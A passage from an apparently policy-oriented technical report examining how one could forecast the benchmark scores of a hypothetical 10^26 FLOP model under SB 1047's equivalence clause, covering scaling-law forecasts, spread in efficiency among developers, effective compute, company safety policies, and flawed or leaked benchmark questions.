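Meta used the full two-step method for its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to pre-train. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained small models with between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP and used them to predict the large model's loss on the correct answers to ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. Meta then fitted an S-curve to results from the small models and the older Llama 2 models to convert loss into accuracy. It reported that the forecast only slightly underestimated the final result.

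Meta's forecast is the closest published precedent for forecasting a 10^26 model, but it is weaker than it looks. The loss forecast covered a 3,800-fold increase in compute. The S-curve was extrapolated over a much shorter range, because the large model used only about 50 times as much compute as the largest Llama 2 model. Meta reported a single benchmark without an error figure. The finished model scored 96.9% on it, which is near the top of the curve, where even a mediocre loss forecast produces a good score forecast.

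Later researchers did publish their errors. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained 130 models at Apple, the largest with 17 billion parameters. They skipped the loss and predicted accuracy directly from compute:

−log Q = K/C^r

Q is accuracy, adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests, and K and r are constants for each benchmark. The formula was fitted to models trained with up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and tested on models trained with up to 6.7 times that much. The error averaged 2.0 percentage points across twelve benchmarks, ranging from 0.5 on science questions (SciQ) to 5.6 on school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

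In a separate comparison, Krajewski and colleagues found an average error of 1.5 points for the direct formula and 4.4 to 4.7 for two-step methods. They attribute the difference to compounding, since any error in the predicted loss passes through the S-curve and can grow there. A close fit to the data a developer already has doesn't guarantee a good forecast. On ARC Challenge, one two-step method fitted the smaller models better than one of the direct formulas did, but predicted the larger models worse.

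*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested such forecasts by repeatedly setting aside the model trained with the most compute and predicting its pass rate from the others. The forecasts were useful as long as the largest of the other models had at least about a hundredth of the target's compute, and got worse below that. Within this range, the error was around 10% of the negative logarithm of the pass rate, which means a forecast between 47% and 54% for a model that solves half the problems.

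| Forecast | Increase in compute from the largest model fitted | Reported error |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4's loss | At least 10,000 times | None printed |
| OpenAI, HumanEval problems | At least 1,000 times | None printed |
| Meta, ARC Challenge | 3,800 times for the loss, about 50 for the S-curve | "Slightly underestimates" |
| *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, one benchmark | Up to about 100 times | About 10% of −log pass rate |
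| Krajewski and colleagues, twelve benchmarks | Up to 6.7 times | 2.0 points on average |

The forecasts with published errors cover modest increases in compute, and those that cover increases of thousands of times come from companies that chose which results to show. Predicting the threshold model from Krajewski's largest model would mean extrapolating to about 2,500 times as much compute, and nothing in Krajewski's results suggests that the error would stay at two points over that range.

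Krajewski and colleagues acknowledge that they provide no calibrated prediction intervals, which are ranges within which a new model's score should fall with a stated probability. Someone applying an equivalence clause would want such an interval in addition to an average error, because individual errors can be much larger than the average.

### Why individual tasks resist prediction

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced where predictability is lost as each question is scored. They tested five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. A model first assigns a probability to the correct answer among all the text it could produce. The scoring software then compares this with the probabilities of the listed wrong answers, and marks the model right if the correct answer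 has the highest.

The researchers calculated how closely the result for each question tracked training compute. On ARC Challenge, the correlation between compute and the initial probability of the correct answer was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. The share fell to 40% after the comparison with the wrong answers, and fell further when each answer was marked right or wrong. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

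For example, a small model might give the correct answer to a question a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong answer 1%, so it gets the question right. A larger model might give them 4% and 5%. The probability of the correct answer has doubled, as a scaling law could predict, but the larger model gets the question wrong. To forecast accuracy, a developer also has to forecast the probabilities of specific wrong answers, which depend on much more than the overall loss.

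In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues to see how often scores on whole tasks follow a predictable trend. The score was close to a straight-line function of loss, after a simple transformation, on only 18 tasks (39%). On others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated or showed no trend.

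Small changes in the experiment could also change the trend. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell irregularly in one study but followed a smooth curve in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on computer code instead of web text, the training data that had looked better for CoQA, a question-answering test, looked worse.

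Differences in what the researchers tested help explain why these findings seem to conflict with Apple's two-point errors. Krajewski and colleagues trained every model with the same architecture and, in their main experiments, the same mixture of data. For the two-point result, they also kept a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. They chose twelve popular benchmarks and, when fitting the formula, excluded models that scored less than five points above guessing. Lourie and colleagues included all 46 tasks without selecting among them.

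The figure of 39% is also somewhat pessimistic. A task whose scores jump suddenly fails a straight-line test, even though an S-curve might fit it well. Another task, BoolQ, appeared to show no trend in one study because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie and colleagues describe their result as a finding about current practice.

Averaging makes scores much easier to predict. Schaeffer's correlations are for single questions, and a benchmark averages hundreds or thousands of them. Gadre and colleagues, whose data Lourie's team reused, had concluded that trends are much clearer across dozens of combined tasks, even when the individual tasks are hard to predict. Their conclusion and Lourie's can both be true of the same data. Since SB 1047's clause referred to "general performance", a forecaster could reasonably have used an average and avoided some of the worst cases.

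The training data are a harder problem. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) calls the record of benchmark forecasting mixed. It cites a 2025 result that loss tracks capability even when developers change the model's architecture or tokenizer, as long as they keep the same training data. When Krajewski and colleagues switched to general web text, their formula still worked for general questions, but the models' scores on code and mathematics fell to the level of guessing. The clause in SB 1047 did not specify any data, so a developer could not have met the same-data condition just by following the text.

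### Reinforcement learning and computation at answer time

The formulas above describe pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further, which may include reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, software or people score the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The finished model's benchmark score also depends on how much computation it may use for each answer.

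OpenAI reported that GPT-4 did about equally well on multiple-choice exams, on average, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. A forecast based on pre-training would therefore have been nearly right for the finished model on those exams.

A scaling-law forecast can rank models in the wrong order where reinforcement learning raises scores. Suppose two teams each have 10^26 FLOP. One uses all of it for pre-training, and the other uses half for reinforcement learning. With the replication's constants, the second team's pre-training loss is 1.888 instead of 1.880, so the forecast ranks its model slightly lower. But the formula has no term for reinforcement learning, which may make the second team's model far better at mathematics.

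Researchers have begun to fit separate curves for this stage. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) uses an S-shaped curve, which one can write as

R = R0 + (Rmax − R0)/(1 + (M/C_RL)^s)

R0 is the pass rate before reinforcement learning, Rmax is the ceiling, C_RL is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, M is the compute that produces half the possible gain, and s is the steepness of the curve. If a model starts at 40% and its ceiling is 70%, it reaches 55% when C_RL equals M. The researchers excluded results from roughly the first 1,500 hours of chip time because including them made the fit less stable.

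A developer can use such a curve to predict the rest of a run from its early results. *CoScale-RL* (2026) also cites evidence that partial results can predict final accuracy. But the developer needs to have the pre-trained model and start the run, and a hypothetical model has no early results to extrapolate. The 1,000 problems used to fit the curve also resembled the training problems, so even a correct prediction would not directly give a score on a general benchmark.

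A developer could still try to connect the two stages. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that models with lower pre-training loss did better after a fixed amount of reinforcement learning, and that the relationship grew more regular as this amount increased. Loss predicted scores after extensive reinforcement learning better than it predicted scores before it. The developer could therefore start from the threshold model's predicted loss and add an assumption about C_RL. However, the researchers had enough data to estimate the ceiling only for models with 20 million parameters, about 1/20,000 the size of the largest Llama 3 model.

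*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) starts from the premise that reinforcement learning, unlike pre-training, has had no guiding principle for predictable scaling. The researchers found formulas that accurately predicted runs with up to a hundred times as much compute, but they studied programs that play two games, Starpilot and Craftax, rather than language models. Elo ratings, which measure relative strength, were much easier to predict than average rewards. In Craftax, the best model size did not rise steadily with compute, so a simple rule for dividing compute, like the one for pre-training, would have misled the researchers.

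Forecasts can more easily account for extra computation at answer time when the amount is known. Krajewski and colleagues extended their formula to include the number of attempts a model makes at each HumanEval problem, and the average error on held-out results was 2.8 points. Scores are harder to forecast when the model gets more attempts. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, forecasts for 10,000 attempts had larger errors than forecasts for up to 100, and they required a model with at least about a thirtieth of the target's compute, rather than a hundredth.

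SB 1047's clause did not specify an amount of reinforcement learning or a number of attempts. The reference year gives only limited guidance. Meta said in July 2024 that it had chosen simpler methods for Llama 3 because more complex reinforcement learning algorithms tended to be less stable and harder to scale. A forecaster who took Llama 3 as typical of 2024 would assume little reinforcement learning, while one who imagined a more adventurous team could assume a lot. More data on small models would not settle which assumption is right, because the forecasters disagree about what the threshold model is.

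### Who can make the forecast

A laboratory with its own series of small models is in the best position to make these predictions. It can keep the data, architecture and test conditions constant, choose benchmarks where its models show a clear trend, and check each forecast against the next larger model. The cost isn't prohibitive. At Heim and Koessler's prices, chip rental costs about $7,000 for a run of 10^22 FLOP and about $700,000 for a run of 10^24 FLOP. The larger run would be within a factor of 100 of the threshold, and the pass-rate forecasts were still useful at that distance.

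However, the laboratory is predicting the score its own methods would produce at 10^26 FLOP, while an equivalence clause refers to what a typical competent team would have achieved in the reference year. A laboratory with unusually good data would overestimate the threshold model's score, and one with poor data would underestimate it. In later years, a laboratory would also have to keep training small models with 2024 methods or have kept good records of them.

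Developers also have an interest in predicting a high score for the threshold model, because a higher prediction makes it easier for their own model to score below it and escape the law. A developer can reach a high figure without falsifying any data by choosing among several defensible formulas, benchmarks and assumptions about reinforcement learning. Registering the forecast in advance, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, helps only if someone later trains the model and checks the forecast.

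An outsider, such as a regulator or a court's expert, usually has much less information. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, training compute or data. Even for Hoffmann's unusually well-documented experiments, Besiroglu and colleagues had to estimate losses from the colours on a graph, with a precision of about 0.01. An outsider can train a series of small models on public data, but will learn only what public data can achieve.

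*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to predict scores on 66 tasks. It used results from publicly released models, including versions saved partway through training. The network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for fitted S-curves, and it also worked on model families outside its training data. But it predicts a model's later scores from its earlier scores and detailed losses, so an outsider would need access to a run in progress. It can't be used for the threshold model, which has no earlier scores.

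The remaining data are the published final scores of many developers' models. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a method for such data that infers a few underlying abilities from each model's benchmark scores and lets each model family have its own relationship between scale and performance. An outsider who uses it to predict the threshold model's scores must still assign that model to a family or average over all of them. How useful that average is depends on how much results differ among developers with the same compute.

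## How far models trained with the same compute differ

*Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025), written for the research institute Epoch AI, plots the published scores of released models on two benchmarks against their training compute. With every tenfold increase in compute, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions, and by about 17 on MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in a collection of competition mathematics.

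Adding 12 points to the GPQA Diamond score of a typical 2024 model trained with 10^25 FLOP gives a rough first estimate of the threshold model's score. The slope holds only above 10^24 FLOP, because most models below that do little better than guessing, and some do worse because they misunderstand the format of the questions. The trend on MATH Level 5 is steeper but much noisier. Denain gives no prediction interval for either benchmark, and the slopes alone don't show how far from the line a new model might fall.

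The sample also includes only models whose training compute Epoch AI could estimate. This leaves out many of the best performers, such as OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering). Epoch AI estimates some models' compute from their benchmark scores, and any such model in the sample would make the trend look tighter than it is.

The models also come from different years, and recent ones, such as DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3, score higher than older ones trained with the same compute. If the newest models tend to be the largest, part of the 12 points comes from better methods and would disappear in a comparison limited to models from 2024.

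### Why equal compute produces unequal scores

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) compares 77 models from 21 families, where a family is a set of models of different sizes that a developer trained in much the same way, such as the three Llama 2 models. The paper condenses each model's results on several benchmarks into a few measures of capability. Within a family, the main measure rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of compute (R² was above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit), but models from different families trained with the same compute had quite different capability. These differences therefore probably come more from how developers train their models than from luck in individual runs. Because the models in a family share their architecture, data and training method, this comparison can't show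 which of the three matters most.

Models also differ in their balance between parameters and data. Developers often train a small model on far more text than would minimize loss for the compute used, because small models are cheaper to run. For example, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, and the estimated loss is 2.022 using Besiroglu and colleagues' constants. With the best balance, a developer could reach the same loss using 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, so the imbalance alone increases the compute required by a factor of about 5.5.

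Better data can matter even more, at least on specialized tests. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google trained its PaLM models further on carefully cleaned scientific papers. On two hard benchmarks, the resulting model with 8 billion parameters beat the original PaLM with 540 billion, which had taken about 67 times as much compute to train. The additional training took about 10% as much compute as the original training. On two easier benchmarks, the gain was equivalent to less than a ninefold increase in compute.

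Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate how much training compute other techniques save:

| Technique | Training compute saved |
|---|---|
| Distillation and other ways of reusing a trained model | Up to about 10 times |
| Adding new parameters to a smaller trained model | 20% to 76% |
| Using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer | About 100 times |
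| Using 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more compute per answer, in mathematics and coding | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

Pistillo and Villalobos warn that the underlying experiments were not designed to measure compute savings. The figure for distillation is especially uncertain because it relies partly on examples of distilled models with about a tenth of their teacher's parameters, which isn't the same as a tenth of the compute. In a direct comparison they plot, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a reduction by a factor of only 2.5.

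Pistillo and Villalobos propose lowering the legal threshold for models made with these techniques, for example from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP for a distilled model. Developers would then need a list of the lowered thresholds instead of a forecast for a hypothetical model. However, a distilled model trained with 60% less compute would get the same threshold as one trained with 90% less.

The difference between models trained with the same compute depends on the benchmark, because post-training greatly improves scores on some benchmarks and has no effect on others. Davidson and colleagues examined InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human demonstrations and preferences. They estimate that this training was worth more than a 3,900-fold increase in compute for following instructions, more than a 130-fold increase for some other language tasks, and nothing for many more.

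### Measuring the spread

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate these influences statistically. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and fitted this equation:

ln(S/(1 − S)) = β0 + β log10 C + period + developer + ε

The left side is the log-odds of the score S, which is 0 for a score of 50% and about 1.1 for 75%. β is the gain from a tenfold increase in compute, estimated at 0.79. The period term covers improvements that all developers share, and the developer term covers whatever one company consistently does better or worse than others. ε is the remainder for each model.

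Compute explained 32% of the variation in performance. Including period and developer as well still left 47% unexplained.

Dividing a difference in ε by β and raising 10 to the result gives the equivalent ratio of compute. Among models from ten major developers, the model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as the one at the 10th, after adjusting for period and developer. This is a difference of 1.27 in log-odds. If a typical model scores 50% and these two are equally far above and below it, they score about 65% and 35% with the same compute. On MATH Level 5, the factor was 186.

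The developer terms add to these differences. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. Some of Microsoft's advantage may come from training on the output of larger models, because the calculation doesn't count the compute used to train those models.

A factor of 41 is probably too large a spread to assume for the threshold model. The researchers suggest specialization as one cause of the spread, and a model tuned for a narrow purpose may do badly on a general test. An equivalence clause presumably refers to a general-purpose model whose developer is trying to score well on such tests.

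The estimates are least certain for some of the companies most likely to train at the threshold. OpenAI's efficiency is estimated at about 10 times that of small developers, but the range within one standard error is 1.4 to 79 times. Companies such as OpenAI rarely disclose their training compute, so Mertens and colleagues took figures for some large models from the website LifeArchitect.ai. One of these figures is about 4 × 10^27 FLOP for GPT-4.5, whereas Epoch AI estimates 6.4 × 10^25. The first is about 40 times SB 1047's threshold, and the second is below it.

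This disagreement affects the findings. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of the performance of the best models to scale, partly because they use figures in which training compute rose 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. By Epoch AI's estimate, it rose only about 80-fold. GPT-4.5 also looks inefficient in their analysis, with a model-specific term 1.3 lower than Llama 2 70B's. Substituting Epoch AI's figure while keeping their β raises GPT-4.5's term by 1.4, which removes the apparent inefficiency. When the researchers repeated their analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai figures, scale was still the main source of progress among the best models, but that check can't show how efficient GPT-4.5 is.

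Methods also improved over time. A developer in the first period, which ended in September 2023, would have needed 7.5 times as much compute to match a model from the last period, which began in July 2024. All of this gain had already appeared in the middle period, from October 2023 to June 2024. On this evidence, the threshold model's MMLU-Pro score would differ little between the methods of January and December 2024. However, Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no data on the compute these models use to answer. The date would matter much more if the threshold model could be a reasoning model.

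### The average and the best

The regression by Mertens and colleagues estimates an average result for each level of compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates what the best models achieve, using about 5,000 existing sets of results and more than 2,000 new ones. Most of these models had been post-trained. For each benchmark, the researchers fitted an S-curve that 98% of models should score at or below.

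The difference comes from how the fit weights errors. If a model above the curve counts as much as one equally far below it, the curve runs near the middle of the data. Zhang and colleagues weighted models above the curve about 49 times as heavily, which raises the curve until only about 2% of models are above it.

Their curves put the attainable score at 10^24 FLOP at 56% on MMLU-Pro, 54% on MATH Level 5, 42% on GPQA and 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions. The coefficients of Mertens and colleagues give averages for the same compute on MMLU-Pro, here for models released from July 2024 to March 2025:

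| What the fit describes | MMLU-Pro score at 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|
| Average for small developers | 19% |
| Average for Meta | 28% |
| Average for Microsoft | 48% |
| Level that 98% of models don't exceed | 56% |

The two teams may have adjusted differently for guessing, which could change the last figure by about five points, but the gap between typical and best results is far larger. If the clause refers to the best achievable model rather than a typical one, S* is much higher and the clause covers fewer models.

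Even an average depends on which developers' models it includes. Mertens and colleagues also fitted their equation to only the 61 larger models from major developers. This fit implies an average of 57% for Meta and 75% for xAI at 10^26 FLOP in the last period, with seven other companies in between and Nvidia far below. S* could therefore vary by 18 points among competent developers. These figures are uncertain because the compute estimates for several of the companies are doubtful.

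Fitting a curve to the best models has some practical advantages. Zhang and colleagues found that, before post-training, models trained with more compute often scored lower than models trained with less. The best scores after post-training rose much more consistently with compute. Before post-training, models were already close to this upper curve on MMLU-Pro, but far below it on mathematics and instruction-following. Skilled post-training apparently lets developers get closer to what a given amount of compute allows.

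Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the curves hold for later models. They divided models into four consecutive periods, ending in March 2025, fitted a curve to each of the first three and checked it against models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models at or below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. This error is in the share of models, so it is little guide to how many benchmark points the curve itself is off by. The test is also fairly easy, since even a flat line that ignored compute had an average error of only 3.6 percentage points across the six benchmarks, compared with 2.2 for the S-curve.

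The main exception was MATH Level 5, where the best scores kept rising. In a separate analysis by model size, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the best attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 between the earliest and latest dates in their data, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Part of this increase may come from more training data, which adds compute without adding parameters. Still, specifying the reference year matters more for a mathematics test than for a general knowledge test.

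None of this tests a forecast for 10^26 FLOP. Zhang and colleagues checked their curves only at levels of compute that both periods covered, to avoid extrapolating. Estimating the 98% level also requires many models with similar compute, including variants of popular open models. There may be few or no models at 10^26 FLOP. A developer would have to extend the curve from smaller models and assume that the few teams able to afford such a run would do as well as the best 2% of everyone else.

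### From a score back to compute

If a score rises by s points with every tenfold increase in compute, an error of e points in the score becomes an error in compute by a factor of

10^(e/s)

On GPQA Diamond, where the slope is 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, a 6-point error changes the estimate of effective compute by a factor of 10^0.5, or about 3.2. A model that appears to have an effective compute of 10^26 FLOP could then have between 3.2 × 10^25 and 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP. On MATH Level 5, where the slope is 17 points, the factor is 2.3. Near the top of a benchmark, where scores level off, the slope might be only 3 points, and the factor would be 100.

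Ruan and colleagues provide a general method for calculating effective compute. They combine a model's benchmark results into a single capability measure P, and then fit a straight line, P = w log C + b, to the models of a reference family. Solving for compute gives

log C_eq = (P − b)/w

C_eq, which Ruan and colleagues call a model's equivalent FLOPs, is the compute that the reference family would need to match the model. Researchers can calculate it even for a model such as GPT-4, whose developer has not disclosed its training compute. Ruan and colleagues found that capability measures predicted results on other tasks much better than training compute did, probably because the same compute produces different capabilities in different families.

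To apply an equivalence clause, a developer could use a reference family that represents typical 2024 methods. Ruan and colleagues chose Llama 2 because it was the most representative and widely used open family. Choosing a different family would not change the ranking of models, since P stays the same, but it would change which models came out above 10^26 FLOP. The largest Llama 2 model used only about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, so the line would have to extend to about 125 times that amount. A law could specify the reference family, but people would still disagree about how to extend the line.

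Davidson and colleagues apply similar reasoning to individual techniques. Suppose a technique improves a model trained with compute C, and a model without the technique would need compute C′ to do equally well. The technique's compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. Most of the techniques they examined had a gain above 5, and some above 20.

In one example, a better way of checking solutions raised a mathematics score by 8 points. A 200-fold increase in compute had raised it by 20 points, from 52% to 72%. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, the 8-point gain is equivalent to increasing compute by a factor of 200^(8/20), or about 8.

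The straight-line assumption can also produce unrealistic results. For Google's cleaned scientific papers, it gives a gain of 1,700 on the MATH benchmark, and 1,200,000 when the model also answers each problem many times and submits its most common answer. Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates implausibly high. Their direct comparison, in which the small model beat one with 67 times the compute, doesn't depend on any formula, but it shows only that the gain is more than 67. This kind of comparison also requires that someone has trained the larger model.

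If a developer multiplies its training compute by these gains, only improvements beyond the typical methods of the reference year should count. The threshold model would also have any technique that was already common in 2024, as many of those from the 2023 survey were. A model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and a technique worth a factor of five would therefore reach 10^26 only if the technique was not yet common in 2024.

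### Estimating undisclosed compute

Epoch AI lists models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Its list had 33 models, with another 22 that it suspected but couldn't confirm. Where a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI estimates the model's compute from its scores on benchmarks such as MMLU and GPQA. For each benchmark, it fits an S-curve to models whose compute is known and finds the compute that matches the score. It then takes the median across benchmarks.

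Epoch AI tested this by leaving out a model with known compute and estimating it from the others:

| Model left out | Actual compute (FLOP) | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 times too low |

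The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Qwen2.5 72B was trained with less compute than the European threshold, but its estimate was above the threshold. When Epoch AI left out the whole Llama 3 family, the estimate for a Llama 3 model trained with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP was also above the threshold, although the model itself was below it.

Epoch AI is trying to estimate a model's actual compute, so better training methods are a source of error. It fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, and it declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro's compute because newer methods would have pushed the figure too high. It also excludes reasoning models. In an equivalence clause, by contrast, a better method *should* raise the figure, because effective compute depends on a model's performance, however the developer achieved it. But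 researchers can check an estimate of actual compute against a known figure, such as DeepSeek-V2's, and no such figure exists for effective compute.

If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, an average error of a factor of 2.2 corresponds to about a 13-fold gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles. That is still smaller than the 41-fold spread that Mertens and colleagues found. Epoch AI tested well-known general-purpose models and took the median of several benchmarks, and both choices should reduce the spread. The 13-fold gap is probably the better guide to how much threshold models from competent teams would differ, although it comes from a handful of models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. On GPQA Diamond, where scores rise 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, a 13-fold gap amounts to about 13 points.

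### Effective compute in company safety policies

AI companies have used effective compute to decide when to test a model for dangerous abilities. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI promised to evaluate its most advanced models "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*). According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, the company would first fine-tune the model to bring out dangerous capabilities and then test it both with and without safeguards.

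Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 1.0* defined "scaling" as making AI systems more capable, whether through more training compute or better algorithms.

Outsiders would have struggled to verify a rule based on doublings of compute. At 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, a doubling adds only about 3.6 points on GPQA Diamond, and Epoch AI's estimates are typically off by slightly more than a factor of two. A laboratory has better information, because it can compare a model's loss with its own earlier models' loss on the same text. A mistake also matters less to the laboratory, which would only run its tests somewhat early or late. Under an equivalence clause, the same mistake could determine whether the law applies to a model.

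Both companies have since revised their policies. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI describes Capabilities Reports, which assess whether a model has crossed a threshold at which it poses risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) is organized around a Frontier Safety Roadmap and a series of Risk Reports, which Version 3.4, from July 2026, retains.

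## Choosing the benchmarks and deciding what counts as similar

A developer can't compare S(m) with S* until someone has chosen the benchmarks. SB 1047's equivalence clause referred only to benchmarks "commonly used" for state-of-the-art models, so the choice depended on common practice, which changes every year or two.

### The tests in common use

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, named the public benchmarks on which researchers relied in mid-2024. For mathematics these were GSM8K and MATH, and for programming MBPP, HumanEval and SWE-bench. MMLU and GPQA were also popular. Some of these tests have since become too easy for the best models, and developers have lost confidence in others:

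| Benchmark | Tasks | Later history |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School mathematics | Top models already above 95% in June 2024 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | Up to 94% on the hardest problems even for a model with 13 billion parameters, by Zhang, Jin and colleagues' estimate |
| GPQA Diamond | Very difficult science questions | Leading models now above 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Bugs in real software | Best score 80.9% when OpenAI stopped reporting it in February 2026 |

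The list changed even during 2024. In August, four months after the April text of SB 1047, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 problems from SWE-bench. Developers soon routinely reported scores on it when announcing new models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro. Leading models' scores on that test rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI then audited it for flaws as well. ARC-AGI, a family of abstract puzzles, also came into common use. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all reported results on it in 2025. Epoch AI finds that top models tend to get close to a benchmark's highest possible score within one to three years.

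A test that the newest models have saturated can still be useful for an equivalence clause. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that questions of roughly equal difficulty separate models well only when the models' capability is near that difficulty. The threshold model stays fixed at 2024 methods, so a test needs to be of medium difficulty for that model. GSM8K was probably too easy for it from the start. GPQA Diamond is more suitable, because strong 2024 models typically answered between half and two-thirds of the questions correctly. A 2026 model that scored 93% would clearly have passed them, even if the test couldn't measure its capability precisely.

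But if "commonly used" refers to the time of the developer's assessment, the clause would exclude such tests just as they became most useful. Developers stop reporting a test once their best models score near the maximum on it, and they replace it with one that may be far too hard for a 2024 model.

### Faulty and leaked questions

Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, most of them unpublished. In May 2026, Epoch AI warned in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June it released a corrected version, which addressed errors in 42% of them. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 123 problems corrected and five removed from the main set of 300.

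If 43% of an answer key is wrong, a perfect model scores 57%, and a model that can solve 70% of the problems scores about 40%. The errors affect all models, so they distort rankings less than scores. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a news aggregator's summary, reports that the correction raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. An equivalence clause is more vulnerable because the two scores it compares may come from different versions of the benchmark. A developer might forecast S* from small models' results on the old version and then measure S(m) on the new one. A model that can solve 70% of the problems would then appear about 30 points better than it should.

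Flaws in SWE-bench Verified were harder to find. OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests accepted only one way of writing the solution, such as one using a function name that the problem never mentions. Others checked for features that the problem description left out. The other 362 problems probably contain fewer flaws, since o3 solved them consistently. The 82 flawed problems make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model working only from the descriptions would struggle to score much above 84%. Improvement in the best scores had slowed just below that level.

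A model can pass a flawed problem if it has seen the solution in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning referred to the software release that introduced that parameter. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies about each problem. Each model could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for at least some of the problems. This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the problems or their solutions in training, but it doesn't show how much this raised each model's score.

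Zhang, Da and colleagues had measured the effect on GSM8K scores two years earlier. They commissioned 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, in the same style and at the same difficulty. When annotators saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems than on the old ones. Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's did worse at almost every size, but the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed little or no drop.

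That is only partly reassuring about leading developers. Zhang, Da and colleagues suggest that a model that can already do school arithmetic gains little from remembering the answers. Remembering answers could help much more on a hard programming test. Exposure also tends to grow over time because people keep discussing popular tests online. A model trained in 2026 has probably seen more of the 2024 tests than the threshold model would have, which raises S(m) relative to S* and makes coverage more likely.

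### The software around the model

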